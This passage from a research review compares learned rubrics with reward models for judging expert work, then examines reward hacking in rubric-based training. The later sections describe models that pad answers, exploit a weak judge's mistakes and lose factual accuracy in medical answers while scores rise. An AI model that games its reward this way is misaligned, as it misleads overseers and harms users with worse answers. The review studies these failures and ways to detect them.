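| Gaps filled from the other drafts and the task | 0.362 |
| Faults added from deliberately bad answers | 0.388 |
| Omissions added from answers written to satisfy the rubric | 0.395 |
| Misleading criteria removed | 0.408 |
| Second round | 0.428 |

Recursive decomposition reached 0.393 on the same test. In Rubricon's first round, the largest improvement came from studying bad answers, a step a department could easily copy. Overall, refinement closed about a tenth of the gap between the first draft and perfect agreement, though the model judge's errors probably make perfect agreement impossible.

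Because the target is another rubric, this test can't show whether Rubricon recovers anything the experts lost when they wrote their lists. The method also assumes that the strong model's answers are better, so it may keep a criterion that only describes that model's habits.

### Instructions instead of a list

Yue and colleagues replace the list with an evaluation skill, a reusable set of instructions for judging work in one field. It combines a workflow, which sets out the judge's steps and their order, with principles for particular situations. Using the supervisor's skill, the judge might first check whether the method can answer the research question. If it can't, the judge would rank the proposal below any whose method can, and ignore the interview schedule. Otherwise, the judge would compare the literature reviews side by side. A list of independent criteria can't express this procedure.

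To create a skill, a judge first works through 100 cases. Another model studies the judge's reasoning and the correct answers, then drafts several workflows. The program keeps the ones that work best on the 100 cases, adds a merged version, and has the model write principles for each. The final skill is the version that scores highest on the same 100 cases. The table shows accuracy on new cases from RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several answers.

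| Judge | No guidance | Own rubric for each request | Simple skill | Skill after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 50.6% | 62.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 68.7% | 84.9% | 86.8% |

For the smaller model, a bad rubric was worse than no rubric. Yue and colleagues attribute this mainly to writing the rubric before seeing the answers, so that it can omit the difference that matters or require something trivial.

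The skills did much better, but they came from cases with known answers, while the judges wrote their rubrics from the request alone. Qwen3-8B improved most on safety questions, from 69.6% to 93.3%, perhaps because it learned the benchmark's conventions about what to refuse from the skill. A fairer comparison would use a rubric learned from the same 100 cases. Yoshida and colleagues' criteria also include conditions, boundaries and examples, so a good learned rubric has some of a skill's advantages.

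### What a better list may not bring back

Gupta and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether a particular supervisor's standards fall outside a careful list, and the lawyers' results are only weak evidence that something is lost in this way. If comparisons worked better because they drew on knowledge that takes years to build up, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from them. But lawyers with at least 20 years' experience picked the intended better version in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The most experienced group also gained the least from using comparisons instead of rubric scoring. That group had only seven lawyers, however, and they may have been less impressed by length.

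The department can test for this loss by collecting pairs of old proposals that the rubric scores equally and asking the supervisor twice, a few months apart, which proposal in each pair is better. If the supervisor makes the same choices both times and can explain them, the rubric needs another criterion or a condition on an existing one.

In the remaining cases, the supervisor chooses consistently but can't explain the choice, and no criterion that a model suggests predicts it on new pairs. The department could then let the supervisor compare whole proposals and use the rubric only to explain the result to students. Yang and colleagues suggest a related approach, using the rubric to guide the comparison but not to produce a score. According to *SoK*, nobody has yet tested comparisons against fixed examples that give a reason for each criterion.

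## How does a learned rubric compare with a reward model trained on human feedback?

The supervisor's department could have a language model search for a rubric that reproduces its recorded choices between proposals, or it could train a reward model directly on those choices. A rubric has the advantage that new staff could read it. It is hard to say how much accuracy the department would lose by using one, because most published comparisons measure something other than an expert's judgement.

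### Two ways to learn from the same choices

Xie and colleagues write the two methods as versions of one problem. In pair i, the supervisor preferred proposal yᵢ⁺ to proposal yᵢ⁻, and both answer assignment xᵢ. Training a reward model means finding the weights θ that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula:

θ* = arg max Σᵢ log σ(r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

Learning a rubric means finding the text R with which a judge makes the most correct choices:

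R* = arg max Σᵢ [judge with R picks yᵢ⁺]

The bracket counts 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The first sum changes smoothly, so a program can calculate which way to adjust each of the model's millions or billions of weights. A program can't adjust a rubric's sentences this way, so a language model has to propose a new sentence and check whether the judge chooses correctly more often with it.

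The search can still succeed with very few examples. A choice between two answers contains at most one bit of information, so the 70 choices behind Auto-Rubric's main result contain at most 70 bits, about enough to store nine letters. Its 60 or so criteria contain far more. The rest comes from the text of the answers and what the language model already knew. The model doesn't have to learn what a source or a research question is, only which of these things matter to the people choosing.

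A reward model usually starts from a language model too, but it has to learn how that model's internal features relate to a score, and its training pairs aren't labeled with the feature that decided each choice. For example, someone could have chosen the Ramaphosa answer for several reasons, and a reward model needs many other pairs to work out which one applied. A language model can guess immediately that naming the right president mattered most, although it will guess wrong about a person with unusual taste.

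Xie and colleagues compare their rubric, learned from 70 pairs, with a reward model trained on 26 million, about 370,000 times as many, though a reward model for a narrow task may need far fewer. But if a rubric gets 80% of 70 pairs right, its true accuracy could easily be nine points higher or lower. Seventy pairs are therefore enough to throw out a bad criterion but not to choose between two similar rubrics.

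A rubric is also limited to qualities that words can describe and the judge can detect. Suppose the supervisor likes proposals whose argument builds in a certain way but has no name for it. Given enough pairs, a reward model could learn this preference through any internal feature that tracks it. A rubric would need a description first, and the judge might still miss the quality. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics depend on the judge. Their rubrics improve weak judges but don't bring them up to the level of strong ones.

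### The same judge without its rubric

In Xie and colleagues' best-known result, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scores 80.91% on RewardBench 2 with a learned rubric, while a trained reward model of the same size scores 78.20%. That reward model is from the Skywork family, which includes some of the strongest downloadable reward models. The rubric's advantage looks less decisive in the full comparison.

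| | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, five example choices | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt written by people | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, inverse constitutional AI | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 90.9% |

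Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B scores about the same on average as the Skywork reward model of the same size. The learned rubric raises Qwen3-8B's average by 2.8 points. On RewardBench 2 the rubric adds 6.5 points, but a general prompt written by people for another benchmark adds 4.6. With the larger Qwen3-32B as judge, the hand-written prompt beats the learned rubric on RewardBench 2, 83.2% to 82.3%, though the rubric is still ahead on average. The Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 does much better than any version of the Qwen3-8B judge.

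The no-rubric row is the right control because it removes only the rubric. A rubric-based system also has a judge, and a large judge might beat a small reward model even without a rubric. *Open Rubric System* (2026) beats the best Skywork model by 5.1 points on average, but it uses a judge with 235 billion parameters. ReVeR, the system in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, averages 69.1%, compared with 65.8% for a reward model eight times its size, but its judge can also run programs. Neither margin shows how much the rubric contributed.

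The control changes how to interpret the results in *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). The method learns from about 36,600 preference pairs, far more than Auto-Rubric uses. A language model compares the two answers in each pair and proposes criteria that distinguish them, which go into a shared bank of about 1,000. The method then focuses on pairs that the current criteria rank incorrectly or correctly by only a narrow margin, and has a model write plausible but inferior answers to expose further gaps. For each new request, a small neural network selects six criteria from the bank. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is about fifteen times the size of the Skywork model in the comparison.

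| | Skywork | Judge alone | Judge with learned criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over three benchmarks | 90.3% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Precise instructions | 64.1% | 67.5% | 81.9% |
| Safety, RewardBench | 95.7% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | 96.7% | 83.3% | 72.4% |
| RubricBench | 61.0% | 55.2% | 82.8% |

The criteria barely change the average because large gains and losses cancel out. They make the judge much better on precise instructions, such as a required format, and much worse on safety. The training pairs covered general requests, code, several languages and science, with no separate category for safety, so the learned criteria may have led the judge to give less weight to safety standards it already had. The department's criteria could have the same effect on ethical standards if its folder contains no proposals with serious ethical problems. On RubricBench, whose pairs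 are difficult by design, the criteria add almost 28 points and come within 0.3 points of rubrics written by people.

Sometimes a rubric makes a good judge worse. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system in which one model writes a rubric for each request and another judges with it. Training alternates between the two models. The judge earns a reward for picking the preferred answer, and the writer earns one when its rubric leads the judge to that answer. The pair averaged 74.8% on ten benchmark categories, compared with 70.1% for an earlier rubric system.

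Yue and colleagues then tested the trained judge without a rubric. It scored higher than it did with one, at 62.01% compared with 60.79% on RewardBench 2 and 85.46% compared with 79.37% on the original RewardBench. Training still seems to have improved the judge, since the model it started from scored 57.04% on RewardBench 2, and practising with rubrics may have contributed. The rubrics were based on the request alone, not on an expert's comments.

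Comparisons between papers are risky even when the model and benchmark have the same names. Qwen3-8B without a rubric scores 57.0% on RewardBench 2 in Yue and colleagues' tests and 74.4% in Xie and colleagues' tests. This 17-point gap is larger than the effect of any rubric on that model in either paper.

### From general preferences to expert ones

These benchmarks test general preferences, such as whether an answer is factual, safe and follows instructions, so a judge can do well on them if it has learned what most people want from a chatbot. They don't show how well a method would learn the supervisor's standards. Xie and colleagues learned one rubric from human choices and another from GPT-4's choices, and with Qwen3-8B as judge the two averaged 84.6% and 84.4%. They see this as a sign of robustness. But a department wants a rubric that depends on whose choices it was learned from, and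 a method that learns nearly the same thing from different sources may mostly be drawing on what the judge had already learned.

High scores on general benchmarks also don't carry over well to personal taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. On subjective everyday choices, they scored between 60.0% and 68.7%.

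In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) address a problem closer to the department's. They trained reward models on 1,000 short passages of fiction and non-fiction that a language model had drafted and professional writers had edited. The edits came from an earlier study, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). Each passage has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing, so the reward models learned both that the edited version was better and roughly how good each version was. One of the smaller reward models was the most accurate, ahead of versions based on a 70-billion-parameter language model.

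The researchers tested it on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five collections. The table compares its accuracy with that of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, GPT-4o with five examples, a general Skywork reward model and a program that detects AI-written text.

| Pairs | Trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o | Skywork | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text against human text | 99.8% | 67.7% | 39.5% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
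| Long creative texts | 80.6% | 85.4% | 68.8% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and experts' edits | 72.6% | 41.4% | 40.3% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 65.0% |

The trained model's ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from the first and third rows. In the first, the AI detector gets a perfect score, so recognising machine writing is enough to pick the right answer. In the third, the pairs come from the same collection as the training data. Over the other three rows, o3 averages 70.8% and the trained model 66.3%.

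The reward model's result on experts' edits is still impressive. Prompted models preferred the version the experts had rejected more than half the time, and the AI detector did little better than guessing. A thousand edits evidently taught the reward model something about these writers' standards beyond how to spot AI text. A department that wants to predict one supervisor's reactions to one kind of document has a similar task.

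But Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't compare their model with a learned rubric. The prompted models got at most five examples, and adding more didn't help. The researchers didn't give o3 a list of criteria that a model had inferred from the same 1,000 edits. The edits could have supplied such criteria, since the earlier study had sorted them into categories such as clichés, awkward phrasing, redundant exposition and lack of specific detail.

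Other evidence on writing is contradictory. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts. Both texts in each pair were free of errors and roughly matched in length, so choosing between them was mostly a matter of taste. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, while RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, got 81.8% on the English pairs. This looks like good evidence that putting judgement into words helps.

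However, two closely related models that also reason in writing scored only 56.8% and 62.5% on those pairs. When Xu and colleagues ran the same benchmark on the model that had scored 81.8%, it scored 59.8%. The low average for reward models that output only a score is also doubtful. One of the four is for mathematics, and its English results are identical to an unrelated model's in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. *RMGAP* (2026) found the opposite pattern on its writing tasks, where a Skywork model that outputs only a score got 67.7% and one that generates text to reach its verdict got 62.4%. Written reasoning also differs from a rubric learned from an expert, so these studies can't settle the department's question.

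### Reading what a reward model has learned

A reward model gives a score without reasons, but researchers can look for a rubric that imitates the model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. One model writes candidate rubrics, and a judge uses each one to choose between answers. The rubric-writing model gets a higher reward when the judge's probabilities match the reward model's more closely, and it also receives feedback on what worked in earlier attempts.

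The researchers applied the method to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for ordinary users rewards concrete results such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies" occur, a confident tone, and answers that accept the user's premise. The experts' rubric rewards direct answers, penalises false claims to have done something, such as sending an email, and favours keeping refusals under 60 words. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model chose a page with a better layout although some of its buttons didn't work.

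A developer would want to find faults like these before training a model on the scores. A department could use the same method to check whether its reward model scores proposals higher just for being longer. The rubric only partly explains the reward model's scores, though. For the ordinary users, the judge reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs after learning from the reward model's labels. That leaves about a quarter of the pairs unexplained, and some of those could reflect an unwanted preference that the rubric missed.

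Rubrics learned directly from users' choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model provided a cleaner signal by smoothing out noise in people's choices. Part of the gap may exist because a reward model is easier to predict than a crowd of users. A department with many inconsistent choices could still benefit from training a reward model first and learning the rubric from that.

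A rubric should be much easier to correct than a reward model. If a reward model scores long proposals too highly, the department has to collect pairs in which the shorter one is better, retrain the model and check that nothing else has gone wrong. With a rubric, the supervisor can change a sentence. Sodhi and colleagues warn that it is unclear how reliably such an edit would improve a model later trained on the rubric. They propose testing this by editing criteria, training against the new version and measuring what changes.

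### Does the judge follow the rubric?

Reading or editing a rubric is useful only if its words affect the judge's verdicts. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether they do, using medical answers from HealthBench. They kept each answer the same and reversed the criterion, so that a judge that had passed the answer should now fail it. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When they instead kept the criterion and swapped an answer that met it for one that didn't, the verdict changed as it should in 37.7% of cases.

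The judge in these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old by current standards. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the answers, so some may have been faulty despite the researchers' checks. Stronger judges should do better, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even when leading models checked detailed criteria for research reports and code. Checking several criteria at once saved effort but made the judgments somewhat less accurate, and each additional vote in a majority vote helped less than the one before.

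Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because few answers will meet a criterion that demands, for example, an exact dose, and anyone could guess that most fail it without reading them.

Other experiments show that a rubric as a whole can change a judge's decisions. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two 8-billion-parameter models write their own rubrics for difficult pairs of answers. Most of these rubrics hardly changed the judge's confidence. They then had GPT-5 pick out good and bad rubrics for 300 of the pairs. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was 61.0% accurate with no rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. The test is slightly circular, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected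 one, but it still shows that the content of the rubrics affected the judge's decisions.

A judge can respond to a rubric without applying each criterion as written. For example, a long list of criteria about evidence might make it stricter overall. The department can check by deleting the criterion about sources and running the judge again on old proposals. If proposals with unsourced claims score the same as before, the judge was applying some other standard, and editing that criterion won't correct it.

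A rubric doesn't have to be readable to be accurate. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tests a judge that uses compressed internal vectors instead of written criteria and reasoning. The judge averaged 69.0% accuracy, versus 68.1% for a matching model that writes out its rubric. The compression is meant to preserve the text's meaning, so the criteria may still matter, but developers have little reason to write them out if accuracy is their only goal.

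If the department rewrites a criterion to make it clearer, it has to check the new version against the supervisor's judgements. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when models clarified rubrics without human labels, judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

### Better interface, or better judge?

The best argument for rubrics is that people can use them in ways they can't use a score. A student can read that their research question is too broad and revise it. A supervisor can reject a criterion that came from a misunderstanding. The department can also replace its judge without learning the rubric again, whereas a reward model's weights are tied to the model it was trained from. Sun and colleagues learned their criteria with one judge and then used them unchanged with four others, including models from different companies. Those four judges scored between 77.4%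 and 82.4% on RubricBench with the criteria, and between 55.3% and 63.7% without a rubric.

The argument for using a reward model is that its scores capture differences nobody has to describe. Chakrabarty and colleagues took passages that experts had edited in about eight places and applied the edits one at a time. The reward model's median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although its training data included only unedited and fully edited versions. A yes-or-no rubric criterion about clichés would give the same result until the last cliché was removed.

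Nine professional writers also ranked three versions of 100 texts: the first draft, a random AI revision and the one of 20 revisions that the reward model scored highest. The top-scoring revision had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. When the reward model's scores for two versions were within half a point of each other, writers preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When the scores were more than three points apart, they preferred it 80% of the time. The size of the score gap therefore helps predict writers' preferences, at least for revisions of AI drafts.

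Two other results support the same side. Bridgewater's tuned model beat expert-written instructions on financial documents, and lawyers judged better by comparing whole texts than by scoring them against a list. But neither study tested a rubric learned from the experts' own decisions, so neither shows that tacit knowledge explains the difference.

A rubric's criteria are easy to read, but the experiments with reversed criteria show that a judge may not apply them. This matters less if the department mainly wants to explain its standards to new staff, because people will be applying them. But for ranking hundreds of applications automatically, a readable rubric with an unreliable judge could be worse than a well-tested reward model.

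### Using both

C2 combines a rubric with the judge's own opinion. To train it, a model writes 16 rubrics for each preference pair. The researchers measure how each one changes the judge's margin:

m(r) = log P(preferred answer | r) − log P(other answer | r)

One method keeps the rubric that moves the judge furthest towards the preferred answer and the one that moves it furthest towards the wrong answer. It uses these rubrics to train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognise misleading ones. When the finished judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it ignores the rubric and compares the answers directly.

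With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics. C2 uses about two and a half times as much text per decision, but it still scored about two points higher when Kawabata and Sugawara gave the other judge the same amount of compute. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, C2's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%. A weaker model sometimes rejected useful rubrics as well.

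*LexReward* (2026) uses rubrics to train a reward model for Chinese legal answers, because the rubrics alone often gave the same score to answers of different quality. The researchers paired answers with different rubric scores, some close together and some far apart, and trained the reward model on these pairs so that it could also distinguish between answers that the rubrics score the same. This makes scoring finer and faster, but the preferences in the pairs come only from the rubrics. If a rubric ignores whether an argument is original, the pairs don't train the reward model to favor originality.

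*Support Vector Rubrics* is also partly a reward model, because it scores a pair of answers as

F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is how far the judge favours the first answer on criterion i, wᵢ is the criterion's learned weight, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to request x. The criteria are written as sentences, but the weights and the network that calculates relevance consist of numbers learned from choices. When Sun and colleagues gave all six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. Dawes found that equal weights worked well, but the cues he used were relevant to every case, whereas some of these six criteria probably matter very little to a given request.

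A department could start with something simpler. It could learn a rubric and train a reward model on the same choices, then fit both to a fresh set of pairs:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(Σₖ wₖ(sₖ(a) − sₖ(b)) + λ(r(a) − r(b)))

The first part adds up the differences on the rubric's criteria, and λ is the weight on the reward model's score. If λ is close to zero, the reward model adds nothing and the department doesn't need it. If λ stays large, the score captures something the rubric lacks. That could be part of the supervisor's judgement or only a preference for longer proposals, so the supervisor should look at the pairs where the rubric and the reward model disagree.

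## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a learned rubric?

A department that only ranks finished proposals can use a slightly wrong rubric for years without much harm. The risk grows when someone trains a model to write proposals that score well on the rubric. The rubric was learned from proposals by students who weren't trying to maximise its score, and training can produce proposals very different from theirs. Training also doesn't penalise the model for losing a quality that the rubric leaves out.

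Suppose the rubric gives one point for each source a proposal cites. The supervisor values each relevant source at one point and each irrelevant one at minus half a point. In the folder, nine out of ten sources are relevant, so a proposal with 10 sources is worth 8.5 points to the supervisor and one with 20 is worth 17. The rubric ranks them correctly. Now suppose a model trains on the rubric for a topic with only 12 relevant sources.

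| Stage | Relevant sources | Irrelevant sources | Rubric score | Value to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Early | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Later | 12 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Late | 12 | 28 | 40 | −2 |

This is over-optimisation, which means training against an imperfect score until the score rises while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers also call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the score. Testing the rubric on old proposals would not have revealed the problem, because no student had ever padded a proposal with 28 irrelevant sources.

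### How training finds the flaw

Most of the studies in this area use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each request, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a judge scores them against the rubric. A program then converts each score Rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 15 drafts cite 12 sources each and another scores higher because it happens to add two irrelevant ones, that draft gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. Training then reinforces the padding, even if it arose by chance. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny lead over 15 identical scores would produce the same advantage.

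Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those it wrote before training. This slows the padding, but adding irrelevant sources still raises the rubric score just as much.

### Training on rubrics can work

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics and compared it with the same model trained on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10. The rubric-trained model scored higher, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is reassuring because a model can't raise its multiple-choice score by writing answers that merely impress a judge.

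A smaller experiment helps to show where the benefit came from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench requests and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

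Giving the judge a good answer to compare with helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and turning that answer into a rubric added another four points. However, GPT-4o-mini, the judge that provided the training reward, also scored the final answers in the main experiments, so a model that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes could have looked better than it was.

### Fooling the judge

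A year later, three of the same researchers helped investigate this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies checked the answers but were not used in training.

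Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to pass. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three stronger models rejected.

| Field | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved. The judge made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: it passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited answers with things they never stated, and accepted a related point in place of the right one. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

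The damage also appeared on HealthBench, where a different model did the scoring. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain.

### Satisfying the rubric with worse answers

A better judge can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare answers from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

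On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The researchers found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. The one-point-per-source rubric has the same imbalance.

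The comparison without a rubric probably favoured the original model, because the researchers told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. The researchers also trained each version only once. Even so, a loss of factual accuracy in medical answers is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger conflict after Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

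The researchers saw this problem before training, when they edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A department could test its own rubric this way in an afternoon, by adding irrelevant sources to a few old proposals and deleting their research questions.

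The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the important decision by meeting several easy criteria. Their solution is to put related criteria in groups and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. If the chances of meeting the criteria are independent, the benefit of improving criterion i is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = W · Πⱼ pⱼ

Here W is the group's share of the total weight, pᵢ is the chance of meeting criterion i, and the product covers the other criteria in the group. The department could group "claims have sources" with "each source bears on the research question" and "the text says what each source found". If a writer meets the other two criteria 90% and 10% of the time, meeting the first earns on average only 0.09 of the group's weight, compared with 0.81 if the writer meets each of the other two 90% of the time.

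With groups and a description of what would make each one fail, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, and the HealthBench score rose to 35.0. The untrained model still scored far higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, but the researchers point out that it did so with cautious answers that left out most of what the HealthBench rubrics required.

The results also depend on the field. On writing tasks, two language models judging answers without a rubric almost always preferred those from the model trained on an ordinary weighted sum. This is encouraging for a department that wants help with proposals, although an expert might be less impressed by the answers' polish.

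### A training score that fell

Scores can fall during training for reasons other than over-optimisation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on requests with detailed instructions, using about seven expert-written criteria for each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. Over-optimisation would have raised the score while the answers got worse, so the training may instead have become less stable.

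On 81 other requests, the best of ten saved versions scored 0.795, compared with 0.756 for the original, and its answers were a third shorter. Training on a rubric therefore doesn't always produce padding. But the researchers used the same 81 requests to choose the best version and to measure its gain, which makes the gain look larger than it is. When a different judge scored fresh answers, the improvement was only 0.023, too small to rule out chance.

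### Why mistakes about the best work matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in scoring the best answers. Their argument starts from the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. As β gets smaller, the trained model increasingly concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. The ranking of bad answers then hardly matters, because the model has almost stopped writing them.

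The researchers turn this into a formula for the quality of the trained model's answers. Quality here means the share of the original model's answers that an answer beats, so the average before training is 0.5. Suppose u is an answer's position in the rubric's ranking, from 0 to 1, and q(u) is its true quality. The average quality after training is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The table applies this formula to three rubrics. One ranks every answer correctly, one reverses the order of the worse half, and one reverses the order of the better half.

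| Training pressure (1/β) | Correct ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Reversing the rankings in the worse half soon makes no difference, but reversing them in the better half produces the typical over-optimisation curve, in which quality rises, peaks and falls. Yet both rubrics make the same number of ranking mistakes, so they would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test using a random sample of old proposals.

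Real rubrics seem to have this weakness. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the requests alone, the rubrics picked the better of two weak answers 66.2% of the time but the better of two strong answers only 40.3%. Ties, which are common among strong answers, counted as mistakes.

To break these ties, the researchers repeatedly took the two highest-scoring answers to a request and asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them. In one case, both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met. Four such comparisons raised accuracy on strong answers to 49.2%. In longer training runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on refined rubrics improved for much longer before declining.

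A department could ask its supervisor the same question about the two proposals that score highest on the rubric. The folder may contain few comments on such proposals, since margin comments mostly point out faults.

### Are reward models any better?

Over-optimisation also happens with reward models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, released in 2022 and published in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first, then fell.

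Training on rubrics produces a similar curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and measured its progress on other medical requests. The score from the training judge rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

Ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step reduced the damage, because no single shortcut could raise the score every time. In science, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% when half of the criteria were ignored, compared with 50.4% under ordinary training. But ordinary training had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it then would have worked better.

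It is hard to know when to stop training because the training score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers when given the rubric, then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without it. In their experiments, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models rated the answers highest. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for this kind of detector, in which the judge has known biases that a model could learn to exploit. A department could also have the supervisor read a few drafts at regular intervals and stop training when the drafts get worse.

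To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to train one model against a rubric and another against a reward model, optimize both to the same extent, and track their quality with the same independent judge. Zhang and colleagues come close, since they used the same training settings for both methods. GPT-4.1 provided the preferences for the reward models and wrote the rubrics.

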